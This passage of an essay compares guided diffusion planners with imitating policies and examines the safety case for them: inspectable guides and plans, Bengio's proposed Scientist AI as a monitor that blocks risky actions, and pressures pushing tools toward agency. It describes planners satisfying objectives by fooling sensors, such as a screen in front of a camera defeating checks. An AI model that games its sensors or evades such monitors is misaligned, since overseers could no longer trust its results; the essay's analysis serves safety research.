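The interchangeability argument goes wrong in moving from one equation to one kind of system. Suppose two planners both move a robot toward its charging station in 80 percent of trials. The first imitates demonstrators who did the same and has no guide. The second learned from random motion and has a guide that makes moving toward the station four times as likely, relative to moving away. Their behaviour is identical until someone changes them:

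| Change | Imitator moves toward station | Guided planner moves toward station |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Switch off any guide | 80% | 50% |
| Reverse the sign of any guide | 80% | 20% |
| Retrain the prior on demonstrators who move away 80% of the time | 20% | 50% |

The first three rows show that the guide has a causal role in one system and doesn't exist in the other. The last row shows that the recordings also matter in different ways in the two systems.

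Inference and control also give different results when success depends on luck, as in the earlier gambling example. The lucky event can even be in the past. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, knowing that we will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it very probable that the treasure is in the ground today. Suppose a field contains treasure one time in a hundred. When a planner conditions on finding it, every sampled plan takes place in a field with treasure, but a robot executing such a plan still succeeds at most one time in a hundred.

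A defender can reply that these are all facts about mechanisms, and that once someone has listed them, "agent" and "predictor" add nothing. This weaker claim is plausible, but a defender who makes it concedes that the shared equation leaves out important facts. The labels can be a convenient way to convey those facts. Someone who is told that a planner is an agent in the causal sense learns that it will change its actions when their effects change, which the equation alone does not imply.

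### The safety argument

The safety argument concerns what the design allows people to do:

1. A separate guide lets people test the objective, change it or switch it off.
2. The planner produces a plan before the robot moves, so a person or a program can check the plan and block it.
3. People can limit a system more easily if they can check its objective and plans in advance.

If so, a guided planner should be easier to keep safe than an equally capable policy that turns observations directly into actions, whether or not the planner is an agent.

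Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI, among other uses, to estimate the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and to block the action if the estimate is too high. It would average over many theories that fit the data. Suppose two theories fit equally well, and one predicts a 20 percent chance of a collision while the other predicts none. The average is 10 percent, so with a limit of 1 percent, Scientist AI would block the action. A model that used only the second theory would allow it.

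A guided diffusion planner keeps its objective separate from its model of behaviour, but otherwise it has little in common with Scientist AI:

| | Scientist AI, as proposed | Guided diffusion planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned knowledge | Many causal theories, weighted by fit and simplicity | One network trained on recorded trajectories |
| Output | Probability of a given answer | Sampled plan |
| Preference between outcomes | None | Comes from the guide |
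| Effect on the world | People may act on the answers | Robot executes the first action |

Bengio and colleagues warn that even Scientist AI could bring back some of the dangers of agents if it is asked for action plans, because sampling highly probable plans might resemble maximizing reward. A guided planner samples plans for a goal at every decision.

The visible plan is limited to the variables it contains. Diffuser's HalfCheetah plans, for example, have no variable that would record damage to the floor. Gwern cites a similar warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that when a tool summarizes its suggestions, the summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people. Designers can add variables and guides, as they did to keep the driving planner on the road, but they first have to think of the side effect.

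A plan can also satisfy the guide for the wrong reason, either because a critic overrates a feasible plan or because the objective depends on sensors. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that predicts what a camera will show. If a thief stole a diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, the predicted image could be the same as if the diamond were still there. A planner that relied on these images might choose an action that makes the camera show the desired result without achieving it.

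Steering strongly toward a rare result makes the sampled trajectories more likely to contain a sensor fault instead of real success. Suppose a robot achieves a perfect result in one recording per million, while a camera fault falsely shows a perfect result in one per ten thousand. About 99 percent of the trajectories with a perfect reading then contain the fault. If the planner instead aims for a good result that the robot achieves in one recording per hundred, and faults produce that reading as often as the perfect one, only about 1 percent of the matching trajectories contain a fault. A second camera with independent faults would also reduce the share for perfect results to about 1 percent, but a screen that blocked both cameras would defeat this check.

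*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* includes the suggestion that tools tend to separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it. Diffuser keeps the two separate by default because it optimizes the plan, not a description of it. But if developers trained the guide on reviewers' approval of displayed plans, the guide would steer Diffuser toward plans that look good to reviewers.

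Narrow planners have another advantage. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for a task may use the planning AI itself, since it could be the most capable resource available. A planner whose array contains only joint angles and torques cannot represent such a plan, though one that plans in text might be able to.

Competition may push designers to give up the features that make inspection possible. Gwern argues that agents will replace tools partly because human review takes time. If review takes up half the time of each decision, even an instantaneous planner can only double the speed. For Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion, which took 65 seconds to plan in the large point maze, a ten-second review would add 15 percent to the planning time. DIAL-MPC plans 50 times a second, so the same review would last as long as 500 decisions. At that speed only a program can check each plan,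 and Bengio and colleagues say that a checking AI must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

Fine-tuning also saves planning time, but it leaves no separate objective to inspect. Raising the guidance scale is even easier, but it risks exploiting the critic's errors. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies want this because their customers do. Its examples are language models, so it gives only indirect evidence about planners.

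Gwern's second reason for expecting agents to outcompete tools is that a system performs better if it can choose its own training data, or how long to compute on each problem. Many of these choices are internal, though. For example, Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion chooses which partial plan to extend, and it far outperforms Diffuser in large mazes without giving the robot any new way to affect the world. Designers can therefore gain from internal search while keeping a separate guide and a visible plan, if the task leaves enough time for planning and checking. Gwern also notes that Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.
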